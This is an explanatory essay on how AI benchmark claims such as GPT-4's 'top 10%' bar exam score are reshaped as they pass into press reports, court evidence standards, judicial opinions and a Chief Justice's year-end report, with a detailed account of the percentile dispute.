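# How AI capability claims travel from benchmark reports into courts and legislatures

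## What a benchmark result says and what the law asks of a factual claim

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as pass the bar exam, find flaws in software, or help a novice make a pathogen. Most such claims begin as test results. A developer or university group runs a system through a set of tasks, counts the successes, and publishes the score along with the test conditions. Journalists, lawyers, legislators and judges then repeat the result, usually in fewer words. A well-known example is OpenAI's announcement in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Similar claims have since appeared in complaints, agency orders, committee hearings and judicial opinions, and people who had no part in the testing have had to decide how far to believe them. How much proof they must ask for depends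 heavily on where the claim appears.

### Scores, percentiles and what a test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models with one another or with people. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right.

Suppose researchers test Model K, an imaginary language model (a program that writes text in reply to text), on the written part of a state licensing exam for electricians. K cannot read images, so they drop the questions that depend on wiring diagrams, leaving 100 multiple-choice questions. K answers 80 correctly, for a score of 80 percent.

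A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. The researchers give the same 100 questions to 200 first-year apprentices, and 180 of them get fewer than 80 right, which puts K's score of 80 at the 90th percentile. They then give the questions to 50 licensed electricians, and 20 of them get fewer than 80 right, which puts the same score at the 40th percentile. A reader who sees "90th percentile on the electricians' exam" with no group named will probably assume the group was licensed electricians and overestimate K's standing among them by 50 percentile points.

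K's score of 80 percent is also less exact than it looks. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on similar questions in general. The 80 percent is K's benchmark accuracy. Estimating its generalized accuracy means treating the 100 questions as a random draw from a larger pool. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, or √(0.8 × 0.2) / √100 = 0.04, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent. A rival model that scored 84 percent on this test might well score lower than K on another 100 questions.

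K's hundred questions concern the electrical code, and none of them requires anyone to pull a cable through a wall or notice that a previous owner wired the garage badly. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called construct validity, an idea from psychology. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that construct validity is at issue whenever people read a test as the measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. "Reasoning" and "legal ability" cannot be measured directly the way length can, so someone has to argue that the tasks stand for the quality.

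Makers of AI benchmarks often skip that argument. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half of the benchmarks in the review used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half had no reported validation.

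In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, however, the rankings often agreed as well across concepts as within them. For safety concepts, benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias test that companies report with a new commercial model. The name of a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of what a high score on it shows, although weak agreement does not prove that a test is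 bad, since two groups may reasonably define bias differently.

### The route of a claim and the five changes

A claim usually starts in a research paper or a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. From there it passes to a company announcement, then a press report, then a court filing or committee testimony, and finally a judicial opinion or a statute. Some claims skip steps. For example, a plaintiff's lawyer can quote a company's blog post directly instead of relying on a press report.

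Suppose researchers report that the March version of K answered 80 of 100 non-diagram questions, a better score than 90 percent of a sample of first-year apprentices. The company that built K announces a "90th percentile score on the electricians' exam". A newspaper reports that AI beats nine in ten electricians. A year later, a lawyer writes in a complaint, or a witness tells a committee, that AI can now do an electrician's work. A judge repeats this in the background section of an opinion, or a legislature puts it in the preamble of a bill. Each statement is a fair or nearly fair paraphrase of the one before it. Other courts can now cite the opinion, which has more authority than the newspaper article but doesn't include the table of results.

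Five changes happened along the way, and they are the ones to watch for in real cases:

1. Someone drops a condition. The researchers left out the diagram questions, and the company's announcement refers simply to "the exam".
2. The comparison group changes or vanishes. First-year apprentices disappear from the announcement, and the newspaper puts electricians in their place.
3. A test score turns into fitness for a job. Eighty correct answers become the ability to do an electrician's work.
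4. One model's result goes to "AI" in general, or to a different product. The company might, for example, sell a smaller and cheaper model under the same brand name, which never sat the test.
5. People forget the date. K's score belongs to one version in one month. By the time a judge reads about it the company may have withdrawn that version, or a successor may do far better, so an old result can mislead in either direction. A failure from 2023 is weak evidence about what systems can do in 2026.

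The inference from a benchmark score to job performance deserves more attention than the others, because researchers can make it before the claim leaves the laboratory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes researchers who report benchmark results as general abilities, for example by calling a good score on a mathematics benchmark "mathematical reasoning". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), object that such tests overweight what language models do well, and that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

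Both also worked on the study behind Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which identifies a second gap between benchmark scores and job performance. The researchers put 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and measured reliability separately from accuracy. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds 70 percent of the time may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, so a user can route those tasks to a person. With the same accuracy, it may instead fail on different tasks in each run, leaving users unable to tell when to step in. The researchers argue that an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a worker but not to replace one. Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call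 these findings preliminary, and models have changed since, but the distinction between assisting and replacing a worker still applies.

A benchmark score is still useful evidence. A person who fails the written exam does not get an electrician's licence, and K's 80 percent is evidence that it can give correct information about the electrical code.

### Where the claim lands

In most civil disputes, one side has the burden of proof and must usually show that a fact is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Capability claims often enter the law in settings where this standard applies only at a later stage, only to a narrower question, or not at all. The table gives the US rules.

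| Where the claim lands | The test | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading (the complaint that opens a lawsuit) | The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make the case plausible | The plaintiff, who must allege enough facts but need not prove them yet |
| Expert evidence in federal court (Rule 702 and *Daubert*) | The judge asks whether the expert's method is reliable and whether the opinion stays within what the method supports | The party offering the expert, on a more-likely-than-not standard |
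| Expert evidence in states that keep the *Frye* test | The method must have general acceptance in its field | The party offering the expert |
| Judicial notice (Rule 201) | The fact must be beyond reasonable dispute | A party that asks for notice must supply the information; a judge may also act unasked |
| Legislative facts (general facts that judges use to make law) | No rule of evidence applies | Nobody, formally |
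| Advertising law | The advertiser needs a reasonable basis before making the claim | The advertiser must produce its evidence; the government must prove it inadequate |
| Securities fraud | The statement misled investors on something important, and the speaker knew this or was reckless | The investor or the government |
| Court review of agency decisions | The agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and explained its choice rationally | The challenger |
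| A legislature's own findings | No rules of evidence; courts usually ask only whether lawmakers had a conceivable rational basis | Usually the challenger; the government, if the law restricts speech or another strongly protected right |

The pleading test comes from two Supreme Court cases, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Under *Iqbal*, as reproduced in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, a plaintiff does not need "detailed factual allegations" but does need more than "labels and conclusions". A 2011 U.S. Courts survey of later decisions found that complaints had to let a judge infer more than a mere possibility of misconduct, though *Iqbal* did not seem to have changed practice dramatically. A judge who writes "K can do an electrician's work" while refusing to dismiss a case is therefore only assuming that claim, and a lawyer who later quotes the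 line as a finding has misread the opinion.

Expert evidence meets the closest scrutiny. For most of the twentieth century US courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which asked whether a scientific method had won general acceptance in its field, and several states, including New York and California, still use a version of it. Justice Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced that test in federal trials. *Daubert* gave judges a checklist, which they may adapt to the case:

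- whether anyone can test the method, or has tested it
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- standards that control how people apply the method
- general acceptance, which survives as one factor among the rest

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) now requires a qualified expert whose knowledge will help the judge or jury, and an opinion based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A benchmark might pass *Frye* just because it is widely used in the field, while a federal judge applying Rule 702 could ask for its error rate and for evidence that it measures what the expert says it measures.

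The latest amendment to Rule 702, in force since December 2023, applies directly when an expert infers from a benchmark score that a model can do a job. Its drafters explained that jurors may be unable to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the expert's method allows, so the judge has to enforce that limit. An expert could tell a jury that K answered 80 of 100 questions, but to say that K is a competent electrician, the expert would have to show how the score supports that conclusion. The party offering the expert has to show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, and the committee that revised the rule in 2000 observed that judges rarely exclude experts. The rule covers only witnesses, but a draft Rule 707 would apply the same tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

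Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact without proof. Under Rule 201 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), the fact must be generally known in the court's territory, or the judge must be able to determine it accurately from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. In a civil case, the judge must then tell the jury to treat the fact as conclusive. A judge could properly notice that K's maker published a score of 80 percent, but not that K can do the work, because that is open to reasonable dispute.

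That protection covers only facts about the parties and their dispute. Judges also rely on general beliefs about the world when they interpret a statute or shape a doctrine, and according to the official notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 201*, no rule governs notice of these legislative facts. The treatise chapter *§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* discusses the standard example, *Hawkins v. United States* (1958). In that case the Supreme Court kept the rule that let a criminal defendant bar a spouse's adverse testimony, because it believed such testimony was "likely to destroy almost any marriage". This was a belief about marriage in general, unrelated to the facts of the defendant's case, and the Court narrowed the rule 22 years later. "AI can now pass professional exams" is also a legislative fact when a judge uses it to explain what the law ought to be, and the opposing party may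 first see it in the published opinion.

Legislatures have still more freedom. A committee may hear any witness, since no equivalent of Rule 702 restricts expert testimony there, and in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation" without evidence. Agencies have less freedom, because a court can set aside a challenged decision if its reasoning ignores the evidence before the agency.

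Unlike all of these, US advertising law requires a company to have its evidence before it makes a claim. Under its policy statement on substantiation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), which polices deceptive advertising, treats the lack of a reasonable basis as a violation in itself. Proof gathered later does not erase the violation, although it may persuade the agency not to sue. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the proof it advertises. The FTC also judges a claim by what it communicates to consumers, so long as their reading is reasonable. If buyers reasonably take "90th percentile on the electricians' exam" to mean better than nine in ten electricians, K's maker needs evidence for that,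 and its results with apprentices would not be enough.

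## What GPT-4 did on the bar exam and the dispute over its percentile

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. Four researchers gave GPT-4 the exam and reported a score of 297 out of 400, which would pass in every state using that exam. The percentile ranking came from OpenAI, which did not say whom it was comparing GPT-4 with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, the legal scholar Eric Martínez (2024) looked up or estimated where the same score would rank in several groups of candidates. His results ranged from about the 90th percentile down to the 45th.

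### The exam, and GPT-3.5's attempt at half of it

Nearly every US state requires new lawyers to pass a bar exam. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. It takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, the six essay questions 120, and the two drafting tasks 80. In the drafting tasks, the candidate uses supplied documents and legal sources to write something like a memo.

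The section scores are added together, so a strong section can make up for a weak one. Each state sets its own pass mark. When GPT-4 took the exam, pass marks ranged from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. New York required 266, and 270 was enough to pass almost everywhere.

The first attempt, Bommarito and Katz's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), covered only the multiple-choice section. They bought a practice exam from the NCBE and gave it to GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the first ChatGPT. They tried seven wordings of the prompt (the text a user gives the model) and ran 107 sample exams. With the best wording and settings, GPT-3.5 got 50.3 percent right. Guessing would give 25 percent, the average student gets 68 percent, and a candidate needs roughly 60 percent to be on track to pass in a state like New York. They reported that the model had not passed,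 but thought it quite possible that a language model would do so within 18 months.

Their 50.3 percent was a best case. About three months later, in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the earlier average over all prompts and settings was between 42 and 46 percent.

### How GPT-4 sat the exam

Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of the legal technology company Casetext had joined the team. Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome because its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). The researchers had access to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released.

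For the multiple-choice section, the researchers sent GPT-4 one question at a time, told it to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, and asked it to rank its top three choices. They gave it no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). In half of the runs, GPT-4 also had to justify its answer and cite legal authority. The researchers used three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and ran each combination of prompt and temperature three times, for 18 runs in all. GPT-4 averaged 75.7 percent and beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. It scored highest in contracts, at 88.1 percent, and trailed the average student in torts and constitutional law.

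The essay questions and drafting tasks came from the real July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 each subquestion separately, reworded as a full sentence, because the model wrote more detailed answers that way. One of the two drafting tasks took four prompts. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide the time between its parts. The change probably matters little, since the real exam prints the subquestions too, but it is one of the conditions omitted from the claim that GPT-4 "passed the bar exam".

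Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, graded the written answers on the six-point scale that most states use, where a 4 normally counts as a pass. They compared each answer with good answers that state examiners had published, and asked some peers to check samples. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on the drafting tasks and 4.2 on the essays, where its scores ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. Some of its errors were plain mistakes of law, such as misjudging how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and giving a wrong answer about federal court jurisdiction.

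| Section | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (200 questions) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (6 questions) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Drafting tasks (2) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

GPT-4 reached 270 with room to spare. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed 113 of the remaining 200, or an average grade of about 3.4 on the written sections. It still needed better written answers than ChatGPT's, which were worth 97 points. Adding those to GPT-4's multiple-choice score gives 254, a fail in every state.

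A model can also do well on an exam because its training data contained the questions. OpenAI checked and found none of the team's questions in GPT-4's training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the check because OpenAI has not published the data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, lists that secrecy as one of the obstacles to judging what the result means.

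### Where "top 10%" came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the bar exam in its opening paragraph. It describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but performing at a human level on various professional tests, and gives as its example a bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers". A later table lists 298 points and "~90th" percentile for GPT-4, and 213 points and "~10th" for GPT-3.5. The one-point difference from the 297 that Katz and colleagues reported is minor. They used the average, and noted that their best prompt would bring the total to 298 or higher.

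The percentile is harder to trace. OpenAI's appendix explains the calculation for tests such as the SAT and attributes the remaining percentiles to official score distributions, for which it gives references. Martínez found nothing about the UBE in those references. The NCBE does not publish UBE percentiles, so no official distribution was available to cite. The only other clue to the percentile's source in the technical report is a line thanking the four researchers for conducting the simulated exam.

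In a footnote to the March 2023 version of their paper, Katz and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT would fall below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 would be "approaching the 90th percentile" on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". They described the chart as generally available online but did not say which state or sitting it covered. The footnote is the most likely source of OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's technical report does not confirm this. If it is the source, OpenAI made the claim stronger. "Approaching the 90th percentile" means just outside the top 10 percent, but the body of OpenAI's report puts GPT-4 "in the top 10%".

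People soon credited the percentile to Katz and colleagues as their main finding. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an interview with Arredondo, opens by saying that the model scored "in the 90th percentile". *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a technical paper on training smaller models for the same exam, also attributes the near-90th-percentile claim to Katz and colleagues. Their paper mainly compares GPT-4 with the average candidate and with the states' pass marks.

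### Martínez's comparison groups

The examiners publish no percentiles, so every chart online is unofficial. The most prominent come from Illinois, which issued percentile charts for its own, very similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits the footnote's description of a 297.

February is when many people who failed in July try again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters do much worse: in February 2023, 35 percent of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score drops to about the 68th percentile.

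July has repeaters too. They make up about 23 percent of candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower on the multiple-choice section than first-timers. Martínez therefore wanted a distribution for first-timers alone, and since none existed he estimated one. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The NCBE reports that first-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread, so he took 143.8 for that half as well, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam. For the spread he used New York, the jurisdiction with the most candidates, and this formula for the standard deviation σ:

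σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the state's pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, below which the share of people equals New York's failure rate. His published chart implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

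To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. On his chart, 31 of every 100 first-time test takers score below 270 and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscores 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45 percent.

Martínez's estimates for the same GPT-4 score, all as percentiles, are as follows.

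| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois chart) | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of candidates who passed in his abstract and conclusion, but at the 45th in his results. The 45th is correct according to his conversion chart, which places a score of 300 at the 48th percentile of that group and 290 at the 31st, so GPT-4's 298 falls at about the 45th. The 48 also appears in the abstract of Martínez (2023), the preprint of the same paper, for which he had estimated the spread of scores differently, and it may have been left over from that version.

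The table's 15th percentile for written answers is probably too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if all of them had failed the exam. Some had passed, because a good multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the error to balance out across the two halves of the exam. It more likely lowers both percentiles. Removing the weakest essay writers leaves a group that is better at essays than the people who really passed, so GPT-4 ranks lower against it. The same applies to multiple choice. Still, GPT-4's written score of 140 is below the first-timers' average of 143.8, so its writing would rank low among successful candidates under any reasonable correction.

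### The essay grades

All of these percentiles are based on the score of 298, which Martínez also tested. He reran the multiple-choice section 50 times, at five temperature settings, and GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right, compared with 75.7 percent originally. This replication leaves little doubt about the multiple-choice half of the result.

He then varied the prompt more than Katz and colleagues had. When he simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, accuracy fell to 70.9 percent. When he added sample questions with explained answers, it rose to 79.5 percent. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, or the 48th and 82nd percentiles of candidates who passed. Changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4 by 34 percentile points within that group, more than the gap between the February and July charts.

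He could not replicate the written half in the same way, and he had three objections to how Katz and colleagues had graded it:

- They used no formal rubric. Bar graders get detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question, while Katz and colleagues worked from Maryland's published good answers, whose own grades nobody outside the state board knows.
- They reported no training in bar exam grading, which the NCBE requires.
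- They did not grade blind at first, so they knew that a machine had written the answers. Bar graders work blind, and practise on a common set of 30 essays until they award consistent grades.

There is good evidence that such grading precautions matter. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviewed the research on grading written legal answers and found wide disagreement among experts. In one German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Graders also tend to move toward a grade they have already seen. On the NCBE's new NextGen bar exam, two graders mark written answers independently, and there is a procedure for settling their differences.

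Scaling adds a further uncertainty. The 84 and 56 points in the GPT-4 paper are exactly 70 percent of the points available, and 4.2 is 70 percent of 6. In a real sitting, the state scales the written grades to match the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well everyone else wrote. The true written score could therefore be higher or lower than 140.

Many candidates score close to the average, so a small change in score can move a percentile a lot. Martínez estimates that if GPT-4 deserved 9 points fewer on the written half, its rank there would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

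In the journal version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, published in April 2024, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues cited Martínez's preprint, kept the score of 297, and again concluded that GPT-4 passed "by a significant margin". They did change their description of the grading. In 2023 they had written that peers received "blinded samples" of the answers and assessed them independently. In 2024 they wrote that peers received "selected samples", and that the two graders had debated each score and settled on it together. They acknowledged that they could not reproduce the NCBE's grading process, and said they had marked somewhat conservatively for that reason. They considered it unlikely that any error was large enough to change their conclusions, and they put all of GPT-4's answers online for readers to judge.

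GPT-4 very probably passed the bar exam. Even Martínez writes that the essay grades would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for it to have failed. But the two graders agreed on scores by discussion, so nobody knows how far apart they would have been separately, or the margin of error on the 140 points.

### What the two sides disagree about

Hardly any of the dispute is about arithmetic. Both sides accept the multiple-choice accuracy, the addition of the three sections and the pass marks. The one-point difference between 297 and 298 comes from using either an average or the best prompt, and the 45 and the 48 are two versions of the same estimate. Nobody misread the February chart, which puts a score of about 300 at the 90th percentile.

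The disagreement over the essays is about measurement, so more calculation will not resolve it. To settle it, trained graders would have to mark the saved answers blind, mixed in with those of real candidates.

The gap between the 90th percentile and the 45th comes almost entirely from the choice of comparison group. To learn whether GPT-4 reaches the standard for a licence, a reader needs only the score and the pass mark. First-time candidates are the natural group for comparing it with law graduates, but a comparison with new lawyers has to use only those who passed. Even they do not represent practising lawyers in general, since most of them had recently spent weeks or months preparing for this exam. The February candidates are largely repeaters. It is hard to think of a question for which they would be the best comparison group, and a reader who sees "test takers" has no reason to suspect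 that they are the group meant.

Martínez still calls the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 impressive. He estimates that the score rose from about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 62nd.

### Whether the exam measures lawyering

A bar exam is supposed to keep incompetent people out of the profession, so there is some reason to treat a pass as evidence of legal ability. The drafting tasks are the best evidence, because candidates must work only from the supplied law of a fictional state and ignore real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and were somewhat surprised at how well it did. *Caveat Lector*, despite its criticism, also calls the performance impressive because part of the exam requires memos on complicated facts.

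Martínez points out that the UBE tests general principles that are not the law of any particular state, and he shares Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that exam questions, especially the multiple-choice ones, are unlike a lawyer's daily work. The written half is closer to that work, and GPT-4 did worse on it. Martínez also argues that a model effectively takes the exam with the books open, because it has absorbed an enormous amount of text in training, while human candidates take it without books.

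An observer can also infer less from a model's pass than from a person's. A person who passes has normally spent seven years in higher education and can do many things the exam leaves out, such as interviewing a client or noticing that a document is missing. The exam works partly because people who have the abilities it tests tend to have these others too. Nobody had established that this was true of language models. Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, quotes Katz himself as saying "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se". He valued it for showing people that a machine could do some of the tasks lawyers do. His paper recommended keeping a human in the loop, because GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts.

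### Exams and legal work in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 score is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In March 2026 Descrybe, a company that sells its own legal AI system, gave 200 multistate bar questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that each model missed between 13 and 23 questions (88.5 to 93.5 percent correct). GPT-4, at its average rate, would have missed about 49. Descrybe had reason to make its competitors look weak, so these scores are unlikely to be too generous.

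A model's percentile also depends on which year's candidates it is compared with. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the national average on the multiple-choice section fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, so the same machine score would rank slightly higher against the 2026 candidates.

Models have also improved on law school exams, though the latest results are flat. GPT-4 earned grades from C− to B in a 2023 experiment that Martínez cites. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 take their finals in 2025. They graded it on the same curve as their students, and it earned A+ to B. They repeated this in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which earned A+ to B+. They found no clear improvement but warn that the sample is small (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, TaxProf Blog, 2026). Letter grades also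 have a ceiling, so a model that already gets an A+ in some courses cannot show progress there.

Results from other countries differ by exam and by format:

- **India.** Researchers compared models with the top human scorers for *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those scorers on all four objective exams. On written papers from the exam for advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court, all five graders gave the human answers the higher total, by margins of 9 to 50 marks.
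- **Europe.** Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, tried several models on parts of the qualifying exam for patent attorneys. The best reached 82 percent, short of the 90 percent that they took as the professional standard.
- **Taiwan.** In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the admission threshold on the bar exam's essay questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came near the average of admitted candidates. Other AI models did the grading, and the researchers left out the Chinese composition paper, so the comparison with people is inexact.

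In India in 2025, at least the top scorers still did better on objective questions than on written ones. Passing one country's exam is also weak evidence about performance on another's.

Companies have also built tests closer to the work of law firms. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) reports results on 100 tasks like those junior lawyers handle at large firms, graded by expert practitioners. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 78.7 percent. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 7.1 percent. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, counts a task only if the answer meets every requirement its experts listed.

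The scoring rule probably explains most of that difference. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report by the publisher Thomson Reuters on its own model, lists a score of 86.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on Harvey's benchmark. The update from version 4.7 to 4.8 is unlikely to have raised the score from 7 percent to 87. Chen and colleagues more likely gave credit for each requirement met. Under that rule, a memo that satisfies 87 of 100 requirements earns 87 percent, while under Harvey's it earns nothing.

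## How the bar exam claim spread through the press, the courts and Congress

OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam percentile at the model's launch on March 14, 2023, before any account of the test was public. Casetext claimed in a press release that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam". The paper by Katz and colleagues was still forthcoming when LawSites (2023) reported the result. They posted it on March 15, so anyone who wrote about the result on launch day had little to rely on besides the companies' claims.

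### The first months

The bar exam result was an outlier among the many test results in OpenAI's technical report. Martínez points out that GPT-4 ranked 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, but only 40 points above it on the law school admission test. On the writing part of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5. It ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high-school exam in English literature. Reporters and lawyers mostly repeated the largest gain. Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, told Sloan of Reuters that the bar exam drew attention because people know it is hard, and that they may be less impressed by a machine that passes a high-school test.

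On March 7, 2023, before GPT-4 was public, Katz's university, the Illinois Institute of Technology, published *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers*, which presented GPT-3.5 as nearly able to pass the multiple-choice section. The university's March 15 press release put the same model at the 10th percentile, which made GPT-4's gain look larger.

The second release also mixed up two results. It said GPT-4 scored 75 percent on the bar exam as a whole, when that was its accuracy on the multiple-choice section, and paired that score with the 90th percentile, which OpenAI had reported for the whole exam. The correct explanation appears several paragraphs later. The release called the result proof that a program can do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Katz and colleagues had made a weaker version of this claim, writing that language models "can meet the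 standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all jurisdictions", although the standard GPT-4 had met was the exam's pass mark.

Even Katz's own words differ between announcements. In the Illinois release, he calls the bar exam "an interesting test for AI to pass". In *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, an announcement from Germany's Bucerius Law School, he calls it "an especially important test". The two press offices may have worked from different drafts.

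Professional reporters were more accurate than the press offices. Sloan reported the score of 297, said the 76 percent was for the multiple-choice section, and quoted the bar examiners' reply that lawyers have skills "AI cannot currently match". But her story treated the score as enough for admission to practice in most states, which normally also require a law degree and a favourable character review. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing" and the researchers' warning about errors. Its main mistake was calling GPT-4 the latest version of ChatGPT. In March 2023 only paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, while the free version used GPT-3.5, which had failed the same exam.

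The claim became less precise as it spread beyond the research. An article promoting Casetext on the legal publishing site JD Supra dropped the word "nearing" and stated the 90th percentile as fact. Enjuris' *ChatGPT-4 Aces the Bar Exam*, a page on a marketing site for injury lawyers, compared GPT-4 with lawyers instead of test takers. Courthouse News, a legal news service, likened GPT-4 to a candidate who needs several attempts, counting older models' failures as GPT-4's own. One of those models had answered 8 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, well below chance.

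The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops the exam, also published a mistaken version of the claim. In its magazine that summer, Andreas Oranje, who directs its assessment programs, assigned the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice section alone (Oranje, 2023). He was disappointed that a model with access to so much expertise had not scored perfectly. A footnote cites Martínez's preprint of June 2023, so readers who checked the notes could have found the correction within about three months of the model's launch.

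### The Chief Justice's version

Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the claim in an official federal judiciary report. Every December 31 he publishes a report on what he considers "a major issue relevant to the whole federal court system" (quoted by Howe on SCOTUSblog), and in 2023 he chose AI. He wrote that AI "apparently" can "even pass the bar exam", attributing this to law professors, and warned lawyers against citing cases that do not exist. He also predicted that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts, but that human judges "will be around for a while" (Sherman, 2024, *John Roberts' annual report for the Supreme Court*).

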